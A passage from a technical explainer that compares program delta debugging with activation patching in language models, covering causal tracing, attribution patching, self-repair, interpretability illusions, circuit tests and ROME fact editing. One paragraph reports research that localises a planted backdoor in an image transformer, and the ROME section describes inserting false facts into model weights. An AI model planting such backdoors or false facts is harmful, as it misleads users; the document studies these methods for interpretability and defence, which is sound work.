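3. Record a failure if it crashes at the same place as the original, a pass if it finishes normally, and an unresolved outcome otherwise.

Delta debugging chose which values to write each time. HOWCOME did this at three stops:

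| Stop | Differing elements | Tests | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main`, at the start | 1 | 0 | The file name, `fail.i` instead of `pass.i` |
| `combine_instructions`, midway | 871 | 44 | An extra addition node in the tree that represents the program |
| `if_then_else_cond`, just before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that made the tree loop back on itself |

The middle stop took the most tests because many mixtures of the passing and failing states were invalid. When HOWCOME copied 436 of the values, GCC reported an inconsistent state and quit. Copying the other half didn't help either, so HOWCOME tried smaller groups.

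Zeller calls the combined results a cause-effect chain. The `+1.0` in the file led to an addition node in the tree, the node led to a loop, and the compiler followed the loop until it crashed. Experiments support every link, but to find the mistake Zeller had to judge that `+1.0` should produce an addition node and that a loop is always wrong. Stopping the compiler at more points between the addition node and the loop narrowed the search to seven lines of code, which rewrite (*a* + *b*) × *c* as *a* × *c* + *b* × *c*. The two copies of *c* shared memory, which created the loop.

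### Cause transitions

Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, automated the search for cause transitions, the moments in a run when one variable stops being a cause of the failure and another starts. Their method finds the cause at an early point in the run and at a late one. If the two causes differ, it tests a point in between, and it repeats this until it has narrowed each transition to a single step.

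They compared the failing run `sample 11 14` with the passing run `sample 9 8 7`. Twelve values differed inside `shell_sort`, and the search picked out `a[2]`. Changing it from 7 to 0 in the passing run made the program print 0 8 9, and changing it from 0 to 7 in the failing run made it print 7 11. The full search found three transitions:

| Transition | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| `argc` to `a[2]` | Around the call `shell_sort(a, argc)`, which contains the defect |
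| `a[2]` to `v` | The function copies the cell into a temporary variable |
| `v` to `a[0]` | The function writes the 0 to the front of the array |

The value of `size` is one too large in both runs, so swapping it between them changes nothing and the search doesn't report it. Comparing two runs can't expose a fault that affects both equally.

Cleve and Zeller also tested 129 faulty versions of seven small programs. A reported transition was exactly at the defect in about 5% of cases. In 26% of cases, a programmer starting from the reported transitions would have to read at most a tenth of the program to find the defect. The best earlier method achieved this in 17% of cases.

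### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching makes a similar swap in a neural network but has a different origin. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Some other work on neural networks, including the heat maps of Khadka and colleagues, borrows explicitly from delta debugging.

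Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains the method with GPT-2 Small and two prompts of equal length. The passing prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The failing prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right answer is "John". The second run counts as "failing" only because it doesn't produce the behaviour under study, not because its answer is wrong. Researchers usually call the two prompts clean and corrupted.

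1. Run the passing prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the failing prompt and record the scores of "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the failing prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the scores with those from the first two runs.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" before softmax. Zhang and Nanda normalise the change:

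```
effect = (LD_patched − LD_failing) / (LD_passing − LD_failing)
```

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. If the difference is 3 in the passing run, −3 in the failing run and 1.5 after the patch, the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and token. In the early layers, only the vector at the changed name restored "Mary". The effect moved to the last token around layers 7 and 8, where attention heads carry the information across. This is much like a cause transition, because a different vector now determines the answer. A binary search was unnecessary because the network is so shallow. Tokens before the changed name have identical activations in both runs, which leaves five tokens and 12 layers, or 60 patches.

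A patch can only reveal the parts of the model that handle the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version helps locate where it stores the language. In Nanda's pair, both prompts call for a name, so the experiment can't show how the model knows that a name should come next.

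### Restoring and corrupting

The steps above copy an activation from the passing run into the failing run. Researchers can also do the reverse and copy an activation from the failing run into the passing run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the first method tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the second tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

The two can disagree. Suppose the output depends on components A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

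| The model needs | Restore A in the failing run | Corrupt A in the passing run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No change | Behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | No change |

Testing one component at a time in a single direction will miss either the parts that work together or the ones that can replace each other. Zeller worked in the corrupting direction, putting values from a failing run into a passing one. If a value crashes a passing compiler, it is sufficient for the crash, which means the original value was necessary for the pass. The `a[2]` experiment worked in both directions.

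Restoring a late activation can also overstate the role of the component that produced it. In the passing run, that component received correct inputs from all the components before it, so its saved output may contain results they had already computed. The patch shows that the answer was available at that point, but not that this component computed it.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a 2026 study of subject–verb agreement, uses a helpful standard for sufficiency. It counts a component as sufficient if intervening on it has about the same effect as changing the prompt's subject from singular to plural.

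### The choice of score

A patch may seem important under one measure and irrelevant under another. Zhang and Nanda studied a head in GPT-2 Small that makes the correct name less likely. Restoring the head should lower that name's probability, but the probability averaged only 0.03 in the failing run, so it had almost no room to fall. They therefore missed the head when they measured probability but found it when they measured the logit difference.

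Probability also exaggerates effects where it changes steeply with a word's score. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to the score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the wrong answer's score falls, even if the right answer's score doesn't rise. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that "Mary" and "John" get equal scores. If the difference was 3 in the passing run and −3 in the failing run, the formula gives an effect of 0.5, as if the patch had restored half the behaviour. Checking the two scores separately would reveal the damage.

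### Causal tracing

In an influential early study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored one activation at a time. They called this method causal tracing.

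Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, then edited the weights there.

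Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise to the subject gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another subject of the same length, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together also contributed to the sharpness. In one comparison, it gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

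Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, which is one of several ways an overwritten activation can mislead. In the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After noise, they put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other. Swapping the names kept the usual pattern with the roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the earlier results, and on some arithmetic tasks replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable pair exists.

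### Making the two runs match

| Requirement | Program | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment in both runs | Same line, reached through the same function calls | Same layer and token position |
| Matching values | Requires a search for corresponding data structures | Arrays have the same shape |
| Mixed state | May crash or stop with an error | Always gives an output |

Zeller couldn't copy every variable from one run to the other because some variables hold memory addresses. An address from one run is usually invalid in the other, and writing it there would crash the compiler immediately. HOWCOME therefore represented each state as a memory graph, with values as nodes and the ways of reaching them as edges. It matched the two graphs and turned their differences into separate changes, such as "insert a 15 into this list" or "delete the 20". Finding the best match can take impractically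 long, so for large graphs it used a good match that might not be the best. Extracting each GCC state took 15 to 20 minutes.

A researcher with two prompts of equal length needs none of this, but the same position in each prompt may not hold corresponding words. If one name takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later word is one position off. A patch might then copy the activation at "gave" onto "the" without causing an error, because the arrays still have the same shape. Researchers avoid this by choosing prompts whose tokens line up, which limits what they can study. For a long conversation in which a model went wrong, there is rarely a closely matching one with the same number of tokens in which it didn't.

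HOWCOME used GCC's errors to identify unresolved tests. A transformer produces no such errors, so researchers have to decide for themselves which results to discard.

### Do a few values decide the answer?

Zeller expected his method to work because, in a well-organised program, only a few variables should control any one behaviour. This held in his case study, where a single element remained at each of the 12 stops in five programs. He warned that the method might fail for numerical and cryptographic programs, in which a large part of the state can decide the outcome.

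A forward pass is a numerical program, but applying this debugging method to one has given mixed results. A deliberately planted fault can be concentrated in a very small part of the model's state. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) treat attention weights as program state and cite delta debugging as an inspiration. They studied an image transformer with a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a certain pattern. When they stopped the model from attending to the pattern in 100 images on which the attack had worked, the attack worked on only three. When they blocked attention to any other part of the image instead, it still worked on an average of 99.3.

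Ordinary behaviour is less concentrated. *Query Circuits* (2025) looked for circuits behind a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to exam questions. Circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections, or 1.3%, reproduced the full model's behaviour only partly, scoring about 0.6 for faithfulness. Even 5,000 connections are far more than one pointer. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) concludes that computation in language models is relatively dense, that how dense it is varies with the input, and that the largest connections are often not enough to reproduce the output.

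Other work is more optimistic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits involve relatively few neurons. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), 82.2% of the coefficients linking features to a judgement about grammar were below 0.01, while the top five were all above 10. However, the method favours small coefficients when it fits the circuit, which creates some of this concentration.

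Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each test requires. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" may depend on a few heads, even if reproducing the probability of every word in the vocabulary takes most of the network. *Sparse or Dense?* recommends the stricter test because a poor circuit can pass a simple test. The size of the swapped parts also matters. The vector that Meng and colleagues restored contains 1,600 numbers, so their result narrowed down the location much more than the values. A transformer falls somewhere between a compiler and a cipher on Zeller's scale, because swaps can often find the layer and token where two similar prompts diverge but rarely reduce the difference to one number.

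### A cheaper approximation

Every patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at every token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. A gradient shows how fast the score would change if an activation changed very slightly:

```
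estimated effect = (a_passing − a_failing) · gradient of the score at a_failing
```

Nanda calculates that, for GPT-2 XL, estimating the effects of patches from gradients is about 30,000 times faster than running each patch. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose the later layers turn an activation *a* into a score of *a*², and the patch changes *a* from 1 to 3. The score rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The gradient at 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change in *a*, also 2, gives an estimate of 4, half the true effect.

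Nanda found the estimates decent for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but bad for replacing a whole residual stream. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found almost no correlation (0.006) between the estimates and the results of real patches for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Their method, which replaces the gradients with different coefficients, reached 0.956 with a similar amount of computation.

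Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, whose response isn't a straight line. They add a second-order term that measures how the gradient itself changes. In the *a*² example, this term is 4, which gives the correct total of 8. Real networks are less tidy, so they also tried splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one. The table shows the average error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects:

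| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A single correction can overshoot, as it did on Pythia, and even five steps hardly helped in the tests on facts. Those tests put a random token in the prompt instead of a matching one, which may have made the change too large for any local estimate to be accurate.

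These errors can hide important parts of a network. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates with real patches would have missed it. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied why language models make mistakes in closing parentheses, tried a similar approximation but didn't get reasonably faithful circuits. It then used real patches instead, testing only the attention heads to save computing time.

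A few real patches can also improve the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

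### From a swap to an algorithm

A successful patch shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents or which algorithm uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of when swaps support those further claims. The researcher writes down an algorithm and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables, then makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs agree. The share of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

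Their example is a network that receives four shapes and must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. The proposed algorithm is:

```
Y1 = (shape 1 = shape 2)
Y2 = (shape 3 = shape 4)
output = (Y1 = Y2)
```

| Run | Shapes | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Second | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
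| First, with Y2 from the second | as in the first run | True | True | True |

If four particular neurons represent Y2, copying them from the second run into the first should change the network's answer to True. This is a demanding test because both runs gave False, so overwriting the first run entirely with the second would still give False. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's on every such swap.

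A trained network may spread Y2 over neurons that also represent other things. Suppose the sum of two neurons' values represents a variable, and their difference represents something else. The values are (3, 1) in the first run and (3, 5) in the second. Swapping only the variable into the first run changes the sum from 4 to 8 and keeps the difference at 2, which gives (5, 3). Swapping whole neurons cannot produce that result. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. With this method, researchers found the same algorithm in a network that had learned the shapes task through training, although the algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights.

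Agreement supports the algorithm only for the swaps that researchers tried and the correspondence they chose. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), current methods optimise directly for interchange intervention accuracy, so a high score may partly reflect how extensive the search was. The score is more convincing if the same directions also work on prompts that were not used in the search. A control also helps, as it does for edits that test a readout, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends swapping in unrelated states.

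## What goes wrong when an activation is removed or overwritten

When researchers ablate or patch a component, the rest of the network responds to the edited value. They usually read the result as a measure of what the component normally does, but the network's response can make that reading misleading even when the code is correct and the two prompts match.

### Compensation by later components

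Suppose two attention heads produce the correct word's lead over its rival. Head A contributes 2.0 and head B, in a later layer, contributes 0.5. Removing A changes B's input, and B's contribution rises to 1.7.

| Experiment | A | B | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both in place | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | |
| Remove A | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Remove A and hold B at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
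| Remove B | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Removing A causes a loss of only 0.8, less than half of its direct contribution. The separate losses for A and B add up to 1.3, about half of the loss from removing both.

When part of a network is removed, later layers can partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, while it completed factual sentences. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the leading word. Late MLPs, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network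 during training, so dropout, an earlier explanation for self-repair, cannot explain this result.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A fixed correction factor therefore can't recover a head's contribution from the measured loss.

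Some of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the rescaling step before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so everything left in it comes out slightly larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

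*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a well-known case of backup heads compensating for removed ones in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must choose between "Mary" and "John". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

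Holding B fixed, as in the third row of the table, requires knowing about B. To find unknown backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each component twice, once with A in place and once without it, and rank components by how much the effect grows. For B it grows from 0.5 to 1.7. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking picked out the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network. The ranking failed, with an AUROC of 0.40, when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so it depends on removing the right heads first. In tests on several mechanisms, the ranking's average agreement with separately measured repair was positive but weak, at 0.12.

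The word "backup" may itself be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components like B do not switch on when another component fails. They oppose its signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and ablation releases that opposition. If λ is the strength of A's signal, B would follow a straight line:

```
B's contribution = 1.7 − 1.2 · λ
λ = 1 (normal run): 0.5     λ = 0.5: 1.1     λ = 0 (A removed): 1.7
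```

A backup that responds only to a failure might still contribute 0.5 at half strength. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing one or two key neurons by graded amounts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. Of 81 later units, 68 responded to the strength of the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two others, depending on the model. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name task also followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

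The main experiments covered one task and one output token, and another smooth curve might fit equally well. But if the account is right, 0.8 is A's correct net effect in a normal run, because A adds 2.0 directly and subtracts 1.2 through B. It would be wrong to report 0.8 as A's direct contribution, or to conclude that B hardly matters because removing it causes a drop of only 0.5.

### An answer where a program would crash

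Zeller could discard a mixed state as unresolved when the compiler rejected it. A network has no such check and returns a normal-looking answer even from a state that no text could produce.

How abnormal the state becomes depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, and a researcher wants to remove this information from a run on a true statement. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement on one scale, on which +1 is the original signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer:

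| Replacement | Neuron's value | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Resampled from another true statement | 6 | +1 |
| Mean over true and false statements | 5 | 0 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Setting the neuron to zero signals "false" five times as strongly as a false statement does, so zero is not neutral here. Resampling may remove nothing or reverse the signal, depending on which statement the researcher draws. Replacing the activation with the mean, 5, removes the information in this example, but no statement gives the neuron that value. In real data the mean is neutral only on average, because the midpoint differs from one pair of statements to the next.

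Rushing and Nanda compared the three replacements on a head in the small model Pythia-160M, using the tokens to which the head contributed most. The rescaling step enlarged the remaining scores on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. For another head, with no later components to compensate for it, replacing a helpful output with zero could raise the correct token's score.

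Resampling at least uses a value the component really produces, but that value may not fit the rest of the state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two neurons whose natural values fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

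Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions moved the activations of language models: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the published findings wrong, because the difference may not affect the later layers.

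A small network that they built by hand shows how such a difference can matter. Three units each output zero or a positive number, and the network answers A if their sum is positive and B otherwise. Adding the average difference between A and B states should turn a B into an A:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
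| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both edits produce the intended answer and an ordinary-looking sum. But the first edit works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that this edit had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

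Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a context signal to the network. Normally the signal had to exceed 1 to produce C. After the first edit, a signal of 0.75 was enough, so a test with a weak signal would have missed the change.

### Defining an unresolved result

Grant and colleagues propose a check that could determine whether an edited activation's departure from natural activations is harmless. The researcher collects natural activations that represent the intended answer, finds those closest to the edited activation, and fits a flat surface through them. The part of the edited activation that lies off this surface is suspect. If that part has no effect on the output, they treat it as harmless.

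Combined with a check on the answer, this gives a rule much like Zeller's:

```
distance = how far the edited activation lies from nearby natural ones
limit    = 99th percentile of that distance in unedited runs

unresolved   if distance > limit and moving the activation back changes the answer
unresolved   if the top answer is neither of the two that the prompts call for
otherwise    count the result
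```

The 99% limit is arbitrary and would reject about 1% of natural activations. For the John and Mary prompts, the last condition would discard a patch if the model's top prediction became "the". It would miss a patch that damages both names' scores but leaves one name on top, so the two scores still need checking separately.

Moving an activation back can create new problems. In the hand-built network, the closest point between the two natural A states is their average, whose sum is 0, so the network answers B. An average of normal states can therefore be abnormal. Grant and colleagues say their procedure is approximate and especially unreliable for effects that depend on context.

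They also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training distributed alignment search. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions that produced less natural activations also worked less well on new classes. Keeping edited activations closer to natural ones reduces the risk of a hidden pathway but can't rule one out.

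### Patching through an unused pathway

A direction found by searching for a large effect may work only because the edit uses such a pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a three-neuron network. Neurons 1 and 3 each equal the input, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so it ignores neuron 1 and normally equals the input.

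| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with neuron 3 from the second run | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with the diagonal from the second run | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the researcher patches the direction halfway between the axes of neurons 1 and 2. This sets the sum of the two neurons to 3, its value in the second run, and keeps their difference at 1. The output changes to 3, as it would if the researcher had patched neuron 3, which actually carries the input, but neuron 3 still has its old value. The sum differs between the runs only because neuron 1 does, and the output ignores neuron 1. But patching the sum also changes neuron 2, which affects the output and never changes with the input.

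Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give the general geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and *w* the gradient of the output. For a direction *d* of length 1:

```
effect of swapping d              ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)
effect of swapping the whole state ≈ w · Δ
```

These formulas are exact if the later layers are linear. Suppose the input changes only the first of the state's two numbers, Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second, *w* = (0, 1). Swapping the whole state has no effect. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. Swapping the component along the perpendicular diagonal (0.71, −0.71) has an effect of −0.5, so the two effects cancel when both are swapped. Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state when the rest of the state would have moved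 the output the opposite way.

In the task with John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found that swapping one learned direction in an MLP reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, but swapping the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. As a check, they suggest removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and patching only the rest. In the three-neuron network, removing neuron 1 leaves only neuron 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing. A second check is to compare how much each part varies across ordinary inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies.

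In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation and argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them as reading well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The disagreement is partly about what the experiment is for. A rarely used pathway is a real finding if the aim is to learn what a network can be made to do, but a neuron that was 0 throughout can't explain how the network answered an ordinary prompt.

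Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle that question, but they measure how often learned directions have a larger effect than the whole state. They tested 90 tasks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. In six small models, they found 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where copying the whole state had no clear positive effect. Directions from distributed alignment search still changed the output at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Three-quarters of the total effect disappeared when they froze the attention weights, so the directions worked largely by changing where later heads attended.

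Much of the excess comes from how researchers train the directions. The usual objective rewards a stronger shift towards the desired answer, even beyond what the whole state produces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

They recommend reporting three things with any learned direction:

1. The effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, both by itself and together with one other region of the sentence.
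2. The direction's effect as a multiple of the larger of those two results.
3. Whether the direction has an effect where the whole state has none, which should not count as evidence that the network uses that place.

The comparison would detect the MLP direction but not the illusion in the three-neuron network, where the diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state. It can also flag a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Their direction in the residual stream reduced the correct name's lead by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. An excess is therefore a reason to run the other checks, but a direction without one could still be illusory.

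### Testing the whole explanation

Testing one edit at a time doesn't show whether a complete explanation is right. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by randomising everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. They compare it to property-based testing, in which a programmer writes a rule that should always hold, such as "sorting never changes the length of a list", and a tool runs many random inputs to look for one that breaks it.

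Suppose a researcher believes that the only information a head passes on is which name appears twice. For a prompt that repeats "John", causal scrubbing replaces the head's output with its output on a random prompt that also repeats "John". If the correct name's average lead stays at 3, the result is consistent with the explanation. If the lead falls to 1, the head probably also passes on something else the model needs, such as the position of the name.

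This method catches information that an explanation leaves out. It is poor at catching explanations that include too much, because if every detail is treated as important, there is nothing left to randomise. Averaging can also hide replacements that help on some prompts and hurt on others. Since each component may receive values from a different prompt, the combined state can be as unnatural as in other kinds of patching.

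Statistical tests can show whether a proposed circuit does better than chance would allow. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, introduced five:

| Test | What a good circuit should do | What the test catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full model about as often as it loses to it | A circuit that is consistently better or worse | Large differences in both directions |
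| Independence | Leave a remainder whose performance is unrelated to the full model's | Relevant parts outside the circuit, including backups | Weak relationships in a small sample |
| Minimality | Lose more from removing any connection than from removing a random added one | Superfluous connections | Groups of connections that can go only together |
| Sufficiency | Match the model better than random circuits do | A circuit no better than a random choice | Missing parts, if the random circuits are poor |
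| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than random circuits do | A circuit that hardly matters | Other circuits for the same behaviour |

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from hand-programmed networks behaved as perfect circuits should, but the four found in trained transformers did not fully meet the standard. The best of those four, a circuit for continuing repeated text, passed two of the first three tests. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits hardly affected how well those circuits matched the model.

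For the first three tests, a circuit passes if the data do not show a violation, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Using fewer prompts makes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests harder to pass, because the researcher needs enough evidence to show that the circuit beats the random ones. Beating random circuits of the same size is fairly easy, but beating much larger ones is strong evidence.

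All five tests need a replacement value for every connection outside the circuit, usually zero or the value from a similar prompt. If a circuit passes with one and fails with the other, the result may reflect the choice of replacement value rather than the circuit.

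## From a located cause to a repair

In the faulty sorting program `sample`, the chain of causes leads back to the call `shell_sort(a, argc)`. Changing the argument to `argc - 1` repairs the program for every list of numbers. Subtracting one inside `shell_sort` would also correct the output, but it would break any other code that calls the function with the right count. Finding the cause narrows the repair to these two places, and the programmer chooses to edit the call because `size` should mean the number of cells to sort. Finding the cause and choosing the repair are both harder for learned behaviour in a network.

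### Editing a fact in the weights

After causal tracing had pointed to MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts there. Their 2022 method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's second matrix *W* as a lookup table. The neurons' outputs at the last token of a subject's name serve as a key *k*, and the product *W* · *k* is the value that the MLP adds to the residual stream. One of their edits moved the physicist Pierre Curie into medicine, in three steps:

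1. Run the name after 50 short random texts and average the neurons' outputs at its last token. This gives *k*.
2. Search for a value *v*<sub>new</sub> that makes the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Pierre Curie is a".
3. Change *W* so that *k* produces *v*<sub>new</sub>.

```
W_new = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ
Λ     = (v_new − W · k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k)
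```

The matrix *C* records how the neurons' outputs vary together in Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from combinations that ordinary text often activates. Suppose there are only two neurons, the value is a single number and *C* is the identity matrix. With *W* = (2, 5), the key (1, 0) gives 2. To get 7 instead, ROME changes *W* to (7, 5). The key (0, 1) still gives 5, but the edit changes the output for any subject whose key overlaps with the edited one. For example, the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) goes from 5.2 to 8.2.

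Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. After an edit, the model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits work in one direction only, so changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

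### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

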